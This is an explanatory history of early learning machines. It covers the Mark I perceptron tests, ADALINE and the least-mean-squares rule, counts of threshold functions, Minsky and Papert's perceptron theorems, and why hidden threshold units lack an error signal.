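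To teach the Mark I by error correction, the operator placed a picture in front of the camera, read the answer from the response units' lights and flipped the switch beside each wrong light. The motors of the active association units then began to turn. The operator checked the answer again every few seconds and switched off the correction once the answer was right, so the size of a correction depended on how often the operator looked, whereas the formula uses a fixed step.

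SNAC's archive record *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* dates the Mark I Perceptron's press demonstration to 23 June 1960. The machine has been in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History since 1967, according to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Lehigh University's exhibition page on Rosenblatt's book.

### Experiments on the Mark I

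Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported tests of whether perceptrons could help search aerial photographs. The Mark I learned to respond to one target shape and then had to ignore everything else. In the following tests, the shapes were always upright but could appear anywhere in the field of view.

| Target | Other images | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
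| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| Cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship against a cluttered background | The background alone | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft in a protective enclosure | Aircraft alone, empty enclosure, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

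The perfect detection rates in the first three rows mean little without the false alarms. In the letter test, the machine identified every E and O as an X and got only 47 of the 100 presentations right. The circle-trained machine responded to 17 of 24 squares. In these early tests the machine had been trained only on examples of the target, so it had not learned when not to respond.

Murray tried two remedies. The first was to show the machine each image in four positions and combine the answers. In a test with the cross as target, this cut false alarms from 16 of 60 to 1 of 30. The second was to train the machine on some of the other images as well. Together, the two remedies removed all false alarms for the cross in 30 tests with single shapes. But the additional training also made the machine miss more targets that appeared with another shape. Shown each image in only one position, it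 found the cross in 39 of 42 such pairs before the additional training and 39 of 60 after. Murray thought more rounds of training would have prevented most of this loss.

The tests in the last two rows of the table were further from practical use than they look. The retina registered only black and white, and at 20 × 20 points it reduced real aerial photographs to meaningless blotches. Murray's group therefore traced the outlines of ships and aircraft from photographs and filled them in as solid silhouettes. Many of the tests had only six or twelve trials per image, and several, including the one with the ship, used only half the machine.

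A final test used a regular grid of dots that imitated a field of storage tanks seen from the air. The training for this test also included rotated images. The machine recognised the grid in all 20 trials at the original size, but in only 40% of trials when the image shrank to 0.6 of that size, and in 20% against a dense background of lines.

### The claims of 1958 and the limits in print

The public heard about the perceptron two years before it could see the finished machine. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in the summer 1958 issue of *Research Trends*, his laboratory's magazine, that there would soon be a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". On 8 July 1958, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious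 of its existence.

Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He blamed part of the hostility towards his programme on the coverage and on the lack of rigour in his own early reports. He also insisted that a perceptron was a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns. But his magazine article shows that the press had not made up the boldest claims by itself.

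The same article contains much more modest figures. Rosenblatt predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units per response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 92% of the training shapes and 85% of new ones. He calculated these rates by assuming that an experimenter forced the right response during training. He admitted that without this intervention, the same model would end up giving one response to every stimulus.

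A newer version of the perceptron, in which the values of the association units gradually decayed, gave some support to the claim about learning without human help. Rosenblatt reported that in simulations this version separated two dissimilar classes of pictures without being told which was which. By 1962 he had concluded that simple perceptrons reached useful results without such guidance only under exceptional conditions.

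Rosenblatt acknowledged in 1958 that the simple perceptron groups pictures by the areas they share on the retina, not by their contours or outlines. As a result, he explained in his 1962 book, a perceptron that has learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina cannot do so in the lower half until it has seen examples there. Murray's machine could find a cross anywhere because its training had covered many positions.

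Perceptrons also had trouble with relations between objects. Rosenblatt expected a perceptron to be able to name the colour of an object on the left, but found that the command "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult. He thought a system that could do this would need to be "more advanced in principle".

None of these limits concerned what a perceptron could learn if size and time did not matter. Rosenblatt held that a large enough perceptron could learn any assignment of responses to a finite set of pictures. It could even imitate a digital computer, but only by learning the right output for every possible program separately. He listed five practical deficiencies:

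1. The perceptron may have to be extremely large.
2. Learning may take too long.
3. It depends too much on an outside judge that knows the right answers.
4. It generalises poorly to new cases.
5. It cannot easily separate a complex scene into its parts.

He attributed the first deficiency largely to the fifth, using the example of adding a million digits. A simple perceptron would have to represent each possible sequence of a million digits as a whole, and there are 10^1,000,000 such sequences. A system that added one digit at a time would need only about 10⁸ states, one for each combination of running total and next digit.

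Rosenblatt expected that additional layers, and connections within a layer, would largely overcome the first four deficiencies, but he regarded the fifth as the least understood. He also experimented with changing the connections between the retina and the association units, which the error-correcting rule did not cover.

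## ADALINE and the least-mean-squares rule

Bernard Widrow came to learning machines from signal processing, whereas Rosenblatt came from psychology. Widrow had earlier studied adaptive predictors, which estimate the next value of a signal from a weighted sum of recent values. Such a predictor can adjust its weights by gradient descent, finding each slope by changing a weight slightly and measuring the change in the average squared error. Widrow moved from MIT to Stanford in 1959. According to Stanford Engineering's obituary of him, his first doctoral student was Ted Hoff, who later helped design the first microprocessor. In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) applied the theory of adaptive predictors to a threshold unit they called ADALINE, for "adaptive linear neuron".

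ADALINE's inputs and output are all +1 or −1, and once trained, it works like any other threshold unit. Widrow and Hoff calculated the training error by comparing the target with the weighted sum, before the threshold is applied, whereas Rosenblatt's error-correcting rule compares the target with the unit's output. Nilsson and Kleyko (2026), in *A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners*, present the two rules as the same weight update with the error taken at different points. Widrow and Hoff worked independently of Rosenblatt's group, and Widrow and Lehr date both rules to 1959.

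### Seventeen knobs and a meter

The first ADALINE was about the size of a lunch pail. The operator entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each supplying +1 or −1. Sixteen knobs set the weights, a seventeenth set the bias, and a meter showed the weighted sum. The machine had no threshold device, because the operator applied the threshold by reading the meter.

Widrow and Hoff remarked that the training routine required no thought. The operator set a pattern and its target, then flipped a switch to make the meter show the difference between the target and the weighted sum. The operator then turned all 17 knobs, each just far enough to remove a seventeenth of the error. If the target was 60 on the meter's scale and the sum was 26, each knob had to change the reading by 2, so the operator raised the weights with an input of +1 and lowered those with an input of −1. This brought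 the error to zero, and the operator went on to the next pattern.

Each correction slightly upset the earlier ones, but over many patterns the errors became small. In one experiment the machine learned six patterns shaped like the letters T, G and F, with targets of 60 for each T, 0 for each G and −60 for each F. Widrow and Hoff's theory predicted that the remaining misadjustment of the weights would shrink to roughly 37% of its size every 17 patterns, and they offered the experiment's learning curve as confirmation.

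Widrow and Lehr recall that the rule had existed for several months as a way to reduce errors before anyone discovered that it follows a gradient. The original idea was to correct the error on the current pattern while disturbing earlier learning as little as possible. Equal turns of the knobs do this, since no smaller overall change in the weights would remove the same error. The report of June 1960 already contains the gradient derivation, so the discovery came before then. The discovery led to the rule's name, least mean squares (LMS).

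### Deriving the rule from one example

Let s be the weighted sum for one example, d the target, and e = d − s the error. The squared error is

e² = (d − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − wₙxₙ − b)².

If w₁ rises by a small amount, s changes by x₁ times that amount, and e changes by −x₁ times that amount. The slope of e² with respect to w₁ is therefore 2e × (−x₁), or −2ex₁. Moving the weight against this slope, with the constant 2 absorbed into the step size, gives the LMS rule:

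change in weight = step size × (target − weighted sum) × input.

The bias follows the same rule with an input of 1. On the machine with 17 knobs, every input was +1 or −1, so the 17 slopes differed only in sign. Turning every knob by the same amount was therefore gradient descent with a step size of 1/17.

The formula also made training much easier than tuning a predictor by trial shifts, which requires measuring the average error at different settings. LMS computes every slope from a single error and the inputs that produced it. Widrow and Hoff noted that the machine needed to store only its weights.

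### Why the average error is a bowl

The least-mean-squares rule aims to reduce the average squared error over all examples, but it makes each correction using the slope of the error on a single example. Widrow and Lehr explain that this works if the steps are small. The weights then hardly change over a short run of examples, so the individual corrections add up to a step down the slope of the average.

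AND shows the shape of that average. In Widrow's notation, the target is +1 for the input (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Averaged over the four patterns, the squared error works out as

(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)² + (b + ½)² + ¼.

Each of the first three terms is zero at one value and rises on both sides of it. The average error therefore has a single lowest point, where both weights are ½ and the bias is −½, and it increases in every direction from there. If only two weights were adjustable, the graph of the error would be shaped like a bowl.

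The same reasoning applies to any set of examples. The weighted sum contains no squares or products of weights, so the squared error on each example is a quadratic function of the weights that never falls below zero. The average over all the examples has the same form, so it cannot have two separate low points with a ridge between them. It can have more than one lowest point. If two inputs are always equal, for instance, only the sum of their weights matters, and the bowl becomes a valley with a level floor, where the error is equally low everywhere. Gradient descent with small steps therefore leads to the lowest error available, wherever the weights start.

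With the weights that minimize the mean squared error for AND, the weighted sum is 0.5 for (1, 1), −0.5 for the two mixed patterns and −1.5 for (−1, −1). All four signs are right, but every sum misses its target by 0.5. LMS with a fixed step size therefore never stops making corrections, and the weights keep fluctuating around their best values. Widrow and Hoff calculated how much this increases the error when new patterns keep arriving. Removing the whole error each time leaves the average squared error about 50% above its minimum. By the same formula, removing half the error each time reduces the excess to 25%, but learning takes twice as long.

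### One example under both rules

Suppose a unit has two weights of 0.1 and a bias of 0. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 0.2. The sum is positive, so the unit outputs +1. If the target is also +1, the perceptron rule changes nothing. LMS calculates the error from the sum instead of the output, so the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, LMS adds 0.08 to both weights and to the bias, which raises the sum to 0.44. With repeated updates on the same example, the sum approaches 1.

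The table gives the errors for other weighted sums when the target is +1.

| Weighted sum | Output | Error in the perceptron rule | Error in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

Correcting the second case is useful in practice because a sum of 0.2 is so close to the threshold that a little noise or a drifting component could flip the answer. *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices* (McGahan and Treado, 1964), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, recommended keeping the sums well away from zero for this reason. In the last row, however, LMS lowers a sum that is safely on the right side of the threshold.

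### Inseparable data

When the data are not linearly separable, the perceptron rule never stops adjusting the weights. Widrow and Lehr add that the weights usually drift towards zero, so even a small correction can change many of the unit's outputs.

LMS settles when examples conflict because their errors can balance. Suppose the same pattern appears ten times, nine times with a target of +1 and once, mislabelled, with −1. At a weighted sum of 0.8, the nine correct examples each have an error of 0.2 and the mislabelled one has an error of −1.8. The errors add up to zero, so the weights don't change on average. The unit answers +1, the best single answer for this pattern.

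LMS can approach a stable result that isn't useful. For XOR in Widrow's notation, the average squared error is 1 + w₁² + w₂² + b², which is lowest when both weights and the bias are zero. The weighted sum is then zero for every pattern. LMS approaches this point even though other weights would classify three of the four patterns correctly.

### Separable data that LMS fails to separate

LMS can also fail where the perceptron rule is certain to succeed. Suppose a unit has one input, which for this example can be any number. The target is −1 for inputs 0 and 1 and +1 for inputs 2 and 9, so any boundary between 1 and 2 separates the classes. The table compares the weights at the bottom of the bowl with weights that put the boundary at 1.5.

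| Input | Target | Sum at the lowest average error (weight 0.2, bias −0.6) | Sum with the boundary at 1.5 (weight 2, bias −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 9 | +1 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Average squared error | | 0.5 | 50 |

The weights with the lowest average squared error misclassify the input 2. The other weights classify every input correctly, but their error is a hundred times as large, almost entirely because the input 9 produces a sum of 15 where the target is 1. LMS minimizes this error, so it favors the first set of weights, even though 15 is on the correct side of the threshold.

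McGahan and Treado traced the problem to the rule's use of the same target magnitude for every weighted sum. When there are more examples than adjustable weights, it may be impossible to meet this target for all of them, even if the classes are separable. The sums for AND differ in magnitude and still give the right answers, but the rule does not guarantee this in general.

In a doctoral thesis that Widrow and Lehr describe, Mays changed the rule to make an LMS correction only if the answer is wrong or the weighted sum lies within a chosen distance of zero. The input 9 would then no longer pull the boundary out of place. Mays proved that, with suitable settings, this version separates any separable set of examples in a finite number of steps. It regains the perceptron's guarantee by taking the threshold's decision into account again, but as a result its error surface is no longer a simple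 bowl.

### Tests and early applications

Widrow and Hoff tested how many examples ADALINE needs. They drew the letters X, T, C and J on a 3 × 3 grid and made 25 noisy copies of each by introducing errors in 10% of the positions. The target output was +1 for X and C and −1 for T and J. After slow training on all 100 patterns, ADALINE misclassified 12 of them. They then trained it from zero on only ten patterns, chosen at random, and tested it on all 100. In four such trials, it misclassified 25, 19, 20 and 28 patterns.

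On average, these trials produced about 92% more mistakes than training on the full set. The predicted excess was 100%, which is the number of adjustable weights (ten, including the bias) divided by the number of training patterns (also ten). The agreement is good for such a small experiment, though the 100 test patterns included the ten used in training. Widrow and Hoff concluded that a unit needs several times as many examples as it has inputs, and that five times as many would keep the excess to around 20%.

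In a computer simulation, McGahan and Treado trained a unit on a harder set of shapes, the digits 1 to 9 drawn on a 7 × 7 grid. They assigned each digit its own range of the weighted sum, much as Widrow and Hoff had done with T, G and F. The trained unit identified all nine digits, but they used only one drawing of each, so the test measured memory and not the ability to read new handwriting.

The Stanford group also worked on speech recognition, weather forecasting, the analysis of electrocardiograms and automatic control. According to Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn*, a 1963 film by the California Academy of Sciences shows Widrow using ADALINE and its successors to transcribe spoken words and forecast rain. Such a film shows that the machines ran, but it is little evidence of how accurate they were.

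Another proposed use was in unreliable computers. John von Neumann had suggested running several copies of a machine and accepting the majority's answer. Widrow and Hoff pointed out that a majority vote is a threshold unit with equal weights, and that an ADALINE could learn to give more weight to the more reliable machines. In the ideal case, it could produce the right answer even if only one machine still worked.

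### From knobs to memistors

Turning 17 knobs by hand for every pattern was too slow for larger tasks. In June 1960 Widrow and Hoff planned to store the weights in magnetic cores with several holes. These cores could hold many levels, keep them through a power failure and be adjusted in small steps. Widrow and Hoff had already built an experimental array for a 5 × 5 ADALINE.

Later that year they turned to a component of their own, the memistor, a resistor that used electroplating to change its resistance. A control current deposited copper on a graphite rod, which lowered the rod's resistance, and a reversed current removed the copper. The thickness of the copper stored the weight, and a circuit could adjust it without a knob or, as in the Mark I, a motor. Two ADALINEs are now in the collection of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History.

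### How Widrow and Hoff avoided the threshold

Widrow and Hoff's stated aim was to reduce the error in the unit's final output, but LMS reduces a substitute for it. The output error can only be 2, 0 or −2, so its average square is four times the proportion of wrong answers. That proportion changes only in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Widrow and Hoff justified the substitute with a statistical argument. If the differences between targets and weighted sums follow a bell curve centred on zero, the proportion of wrong answers rises with the average squared difference, so weights that minimise one also minimise the other. They acknowledged in a footnote to their report that weights which do not centre the differences on zero might make fewer mistakes. The example with the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 9 is such a case, because any weights that centre the differences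 on zero put the boundary at 3, on the wrong side of the input 2.

By 1960, Widrow and Hoff had gradient descent for a threshold unit, but they had obtained it by leaving the threshold out of the calculation rather than by finding a way to differentiate through it. This is possible only if the unit has a target that can stand in for the desired weighted sum. A hidden unit has no such target, so the term "target − weighted sum" cannot be calculated for it. In the summary of their report, Widrow and Hoff nevertheless expected networks of ADALINEs to present "adaption problems of no greater difficulty than those of single Adalines".

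## What one trained layer cannot compute

Networks of ADALINEs were worth building because a single threshold unit can compute little. In the 1960s several researchers measured this limit by counting how many logical functions one unit can compute, or how many arbitrary examples it can classify correctly. Minsky and Papert instead asked which properties of a picture a perceptron can detect.

### The share of functions one unit can compute

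The table's counts of computable functions come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Inputs | Possible logical functions | Computable by one threshold unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

A function of n binary inputs can output 0 or 1 for each of the 2ⁿ input patterns. Adding an input therefore squares the number of possible functions but gives a threshold unit only one more weight.

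A theorem in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, can be used to calculate how slowly the number of computable functions grows. The proof adds the patterns one at a time. A line can divide the three patterns (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) in all eight possible ways. When (1, 1) is added, each of these divisions allows at least one answer for it. A division allows both answers only if its line can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Six of the eight divisions meet this condition, so there are 8 + 6 = 14 functions. In the other two, (0, 0) has a different answer from both of its neighbours. If (0, 0) gives 0 and its neighbours give 1, then (1, 1) must also give 1. This produces OR and excludes XOR, which is one of the two functions a line cannot compute.

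Repeating this argument for N patterns and d weights, including the bias, gives the number of ways a unit can divide the patterns:

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four patterns and three weights this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The formula is exact if the patterns are in "general position", which in three dimensions means that no four of them lie on one plane. The corners of a cube break this condition, so for three inputs the formula gives only an upper limit, 128, and the true count is 104. For ten inputs the limit is below 2⁸⁰, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions.

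### Two random patterns per weight

The same formula shows how many arbitrary answers a unit can memorise. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the target for each of N patterns in general position. All 2ᴺ sets of targets are equally likely, so the probability that the unit can learn all N targets is the formula's result divided by 2ᴺ. This equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so there must be either fewer than d heads or fewer than d tails, but not both. The two cases are equally likely, so the probability is exactly one half.

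Cover put the capacity of a threshold unit at two random patterns per weight, confirming a conjecture Koford had based on experiments. Widrow and Lehr credit the result to two 1964 dissertations, one by Cover and one by R. J. Brown.

A unit with 17 weights, like the first ADALINE, can learn any 17 such patterns. The chance that it can learn a random set is 97% for 25 patterns, 50% for 34 and less than 1% for 51. This chance drops more abruptly for units with more weights. A unit with 512 weights has a capacity of 1,024 patterns. It can almost certainly learn a random set 10% smaller than that, but has only about one chance in a thousand of learning one 10% larger.

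Capacity measures memorising, and it does not limit how many examples a unit can learn when the classes are linearly separable. But it affects how far the unit's answers on new patterns can be trusted. Cover called a new pattern ambiguous if some sets of weights that fit all the training examples give the answer 1 and others give 0. By his formula, after a unit with 17 weights is trained on 34 random examples that turn out to be separable, 73% of new patterns are still ambiguous. After 85 such examples, 23% are. This fits Widrow and Hoff's advice to use several times as many examples as inputs. Cover did not account for similar patterns bunching into categories, which makes real tasks easier than random ones.

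### What was in print before 1969

None of this was new when *Perceptrons* appeared. OEIS lists a 1962 paper by Muroga, Toda and Kondo on the functions of up to six inputs that one unit can compute. Cover named several earlier authors who had used the counting theorem, and traced a version of its proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli. *Self-Organizing Systems*, Hawkins's January 1961 review of networks that learn to recognise patterns, already treated their design as a problem of fitting curves and expanding functions.

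In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) assumed that most readers knew how rare linearly separable functions are. They objected that counting functions ignores what the functions mean. Nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten inputs are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to compute, so the rarity of linearly separable functions does not prove that a perceptron will fail at anything useful.

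In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) wrote that they had found nothing in the perceptron literature about what the machine could compute. This was an overstatement, given the counts and the limits that Rosenblatt had listed, but they had good reason to believe that nobody had yet connected linear separability with the geometry of pictures. According to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert began their joint study around 1963. Turning their intuitions into proofs delayed their book until 1969.

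### The order of a predicate

A predicate is a property that a picture either has or lacks, such as being convex. In the book, a perceptron computes whether a picture has the property from a weighted sum of the outputs of a fixed set of features. Each feature outputs 0 or 1 and corresponds to one of Rosenblatt's association units.

If the features were unrestricted, a perceptron could compute any predicate, because one feature could compute the whole answer and the trained layer would only have to pass it on. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how much of the picture each feature can depend on. They defined the order of a predicate as the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it using features that each depend on at most k points.

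AND and OR have order 1, because features that each depend on a single point are enough to compute them. XOR has order 2. Its weighted sum can be x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where the product x₁x₂ is a feature that equals 1 only when both points are lit.

Some properties that seem to concern the whole picture also have a low order. A figure is convex unless it contains two points with a gap on the line between them. Each feature can check one set of three points for such a gap, so convexity has order 3 at most. Testing whether exactly M points are lit has order 2 for a retina of any size. If each lit point contributes 2M − 1 and each lit pair −2, then n lit points give a sum of 2Mn − n², which reaches M² only when n equals M.

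### Why parity needs a feature that sees every input

The parity predicate is true if the number of lit points is odd. For two points it is the same as XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that on a retina with R points its order is R, so at least one feature must depend on every point. The proof supposes that features seeing at most k points are enough, and then shows that k cannot be less than R:

1. Any feature that depends on at most k points can be rewritten as a weighted sum of "masks", which are features that fire when all the points in a particular group are lit. XOR, for example, becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. No mask in the sum needs more than k points.
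2. Rearranging the points does not change whether their number is odd. If one set of weights computes parity, the average of that set over all possible rearrangements also does. In the averaged set, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. With n points lit, n masks of size one fire, n(n − 1)/2 of size two, and so on. The weighted sum now depends only on n, and it is a polynomial in n of degree k at most.
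4. To give the right answers, this polynomial must be zero or negative for n = 0, positive for n = 1, zero or negative for n = 2, and so on up to R. It has to cross between the two sides R times, and a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times. Therefore k is at least R.

The theorem applies to the Mark I, whose association units had at most 30 connections each. The machine could not have computed the parity of its 400 photocells, however its plugboard was wired and however long it was trained.

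Computing parity remains impractical even when features can depend on more points. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron restricted to masks needs every possible mask to compute parity, and that the weights grow exponentially with the size of the mask. In the simplest solution, the weights are 1 for single points, −2 for pairs, 4 for triples and so on. A retina of only 20 points requires more than a million masks, and the largest weight is 524,288 times the smallest in magnitude.

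In the book, Minsky and Papert used such cases to question the value of the perceptron convergence theorem. A real machine has finitely many weight settings, so it could also find a solution by trying them all. They thought the important question was how much faster the learning rule is than this exhaustive search, and they found geometric tasks for which learning time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points.

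### Connectedness

A figure is connected if all its parts join up. The book's introduction proves that a perceptron cannot test for connectedness if each of its features covers only a small region. The proof needs four figures, which can each be built from three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is loose. If one link goes to the top bar and the other to the bottom, the whole figure is connected.

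When both links go to the top bar, the weighted sum, including the bias, must be zero or negative. Moving either link alone to the bottom bar connects the figure, so each move must raise the sum above zero. No feature covers both ends, so moving both links adds the two increases together, which also raises the sum above zero. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar is now loose. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the two links in place of the two inputs.

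Features that can combine points from anywhere on the retina do not solve the problem, because connectedness has no finite order, meaning that no fixed number of points per feature is enough for pictures of every size. The 1967 proof uses pictures in which every second row is completely black. The figure is then connected only if each row in between contains at least one black square. If there are m of these in-between rows, each 4m² squares long, some feature must depend on at least m points. According to the book, a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join requires features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

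By contrast, a machine that works through the picture step by step needs very little memory. Minsky and Papert described a Turing machine that tests whether a picture of R points is connected, using a working tape of slightly more than 2 log₂ R squares. For 10,000 points, that is about 27 squares. They saw the perceptron as a simple case for studying when many simultaneous calculations can replace a sequence of steps.

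### What the theorems leave open about several layers

The theorems apply to one trained layer fed by restricted features, so they do not rule out computing parity with hidden units. Minsky and Papert considered "Gamba machines", named after the Italian researcher Augusto Gamba, in which each feature is itself a threshold unit that may take input from the whole retina. Such a machine can compute parity with one hidden unit per point. The first hidden unit fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are lit, and so on. The output unit weights these units +1 and −1 alternately and has a bias of −0.5. With three points lit, its weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it fires.

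Hidden threshold units also help with combinations of simple properties. Suppose a retina has three regions, A, B and C. Testing whether A contains more lit points than C has order 1, and so does testing whether B contains more than C. Minsky and Papert proved that testing whether both are true has no finite order. A Gamba machine can do it with only two hidden units, one for each comparison, and an output unit that computes AND. For connectedness, however, they wrote in 1967 that the number of hidden units needed is close to the number of closed curves that fit on the retina, which grows exponentially with the size of the retina.

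The last chapter of *Perceptrons* turned to machines with many layers. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the perceptron's attractive properties, including its learning theorem, to carry over to them. Their unproven "intuitive judgment" was that the extension would be "sterile", though they considered confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. In a 1971 report to their funders they went further, writing that almost nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute but that they probably could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Their own result on parity already counted against this, since no predicate on a given retina has a higher order than parity.

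### The critics and the defence

H. D. Block, Rosenblatt's collaborator, praised the "mathematical virtuosity" of *Perceptrons* in a review, but he called its title "seriously misleading" in a passage quoted in *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), because it used the name of a general class of machines for a restricted subset. Widrow also considered the book's definition of a perceptron too narrow. Their complaint is fair for the machines with several trained layers that Rosenblatt had proposed, but the Mark I fell well within the definition. In 1986 Rumelhart and his colleagues responded to the book's remark about sterility, writing that the pessimism about learning in multilayer machines had been misplaced.

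Minsky and Papert replied in an expanded edition in 1988. They argued that perceptron research had slowed because nobody had found a better way than Rosenblatt's rule to assign credit, and that little of significance had changed since 1969. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, but denied that they had meant the book to kill the field. He wrote that more than half of it was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He blamed a scientific culture in which people wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine, whereas he and Minsky had asked which tasks each kind was suited to.

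Papert was also unimpressed by the new networks. One that Rumelhart's group had trained to compute XOR needed 2,232 presentations of the four patterns. He took this as a mild case of a difficulty the book had identified, since recognising (0, 1) and (1, 0) separately is much easier than learning both in one network. He and Minsky warned that the new results came from toy problems and that nobody had shown the methods would work at realistic sizes. The objection was reasonable given the evidence in 1988, but networks with billions of weights have since learned by gradient descent.

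In a 2011 interview, *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that a different training method had overcome the limits, and said that a network without loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture. The 1969 theorems do not support so general a claim. For a retina of fixed size, a network without loops can compute any predicate if it has enough hidden units. The remaining questions are how many it needs and whether a learning rule can find their weights.

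## Why hidden threshold units receive no error signal

After a mistake, a learning rule has to determine how to change each weight. Rosenblatt's error-correcting rule and LMS do this for a unit whose target is known. A network with two hidden units and a single wrong answer is enough to show why neither rule works for hidden units.

### A network with one mistake

Consider a network whose task is XOR, in which each unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is above zero. The two hidden units, A and B, each receive both inputs with a weight of 1. A has a bias of −0.5 and B has a bias of −2.3. The output unit has a weight of 1 from A, a weight of −1 from B and a bias of −0.5.

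| Input | A's sum | A | B's sum | B | Output unit's sum | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | −2.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The network is wrong only for (1, 1), where B should fire but its sum is 0.3 too low. Any bias for B above −2 and no higher than −1 would correct the mistake.

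### The missing target

For the input (1, 1), the output unit's target minus its output is −1. With a step size of 1, the perceptron rule therefore lowers the weight from A to 0 and the bias to −1.5. It leaves the weight from B unchanged because B was silent. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 1) and the wrong one for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Further training of the output unit cannot help, because A fires and B stays silent for all three inputs, so the output unit cannot distinguish them.

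Neither rule can be applied to A and B, because the examples contain no targets for them, and working backwards from the output does not supply any. With the original output weights, the output unit fires only if A fires and B does not. The other three combinations all produce the target output for (1, 1), so the example does not determine which of them A and B should adopt. Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that the desired state of an association unit "is unknown", and that one can ask only that its activity help the perceptron to learn. Widrow and Lehr describe obtaining error signals for hidden units as the fundamental difficulty in adapting a layered network.

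Two simple substitutes also fail. One is to give A and B the output unit's target, but then each would have to learn XOR, which no single unit can compute. The other is to treat every unit as wrong whenever the network is wrong. Rosenblatt tested this on two output units that should answer +1 and −1 but both answer +1. Correcting both changes both answers to −1, which is still wrong, and the next correction changes them back to +1.

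### The missing slope

Gradient descent requires a target only for the network as a whole, but it also requires the error to change when a weight changes slightly. In the example, the squared error summed over the four patterns is 1. Raising B's first weight from 1 to 1.1 raises its sum for (1, 1) from −0.3 to −0.2, but B still does not fire and the error remains 1. The error does not change until the weight passes 1.3, when B fires for (1, 1) and the error drops to 0.

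Changing B's bias has the same kind of effect:

| B's bias | Function B computes | Wrong answers from the network |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | Always 0 | 1 |
| Above −2, up to −1 | AND | 0 |
| Above −1, up to 0 | OR | 2 |
| Above 0 | Always 1 | 2 |

A graph of the error against the bias would have flat stretches and sudden jumps. Starting from −2.3, a small step in either direction leaves the error at 1, so a local test does not reveal that a solution lies 0.3 away in one direction. Minsky had described such landscapes in his 1961 survey as the "Mesa Phenomenon". He thought that for really difficult problems they were usually a more fundamental obstacle than the danger of stopping on a false peak. With small steps, the search wanders aimlessly on the flat parts, and steps large enough to leave them are too large for hill-climbing.

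The chain rule of calculus shows where the slope disappears. The rule finds the effect of a weight on the error by multiplying the effects at each link between them. Let t be the target, y the network's output, s the output unit's sum, u B's sum, v the weight from B to the output unit, and x the input attached to the weight in question. If f′ is the slope of the activation function, then

slope of (t − y)² = −2(t − y) × f′(s) × v × f′(u) × x.

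For (1, 1), this is 2 × 0 × (−1) × 0 × 1 = 0. Both zeros are derivatives of the step function. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describe the derivative of a threshold unit as infinite at the threshold and zero elsewhere. Strictly speaking, the derivative at the threshold is undefined, but a learning rule cannot use an infinite or undefined value.

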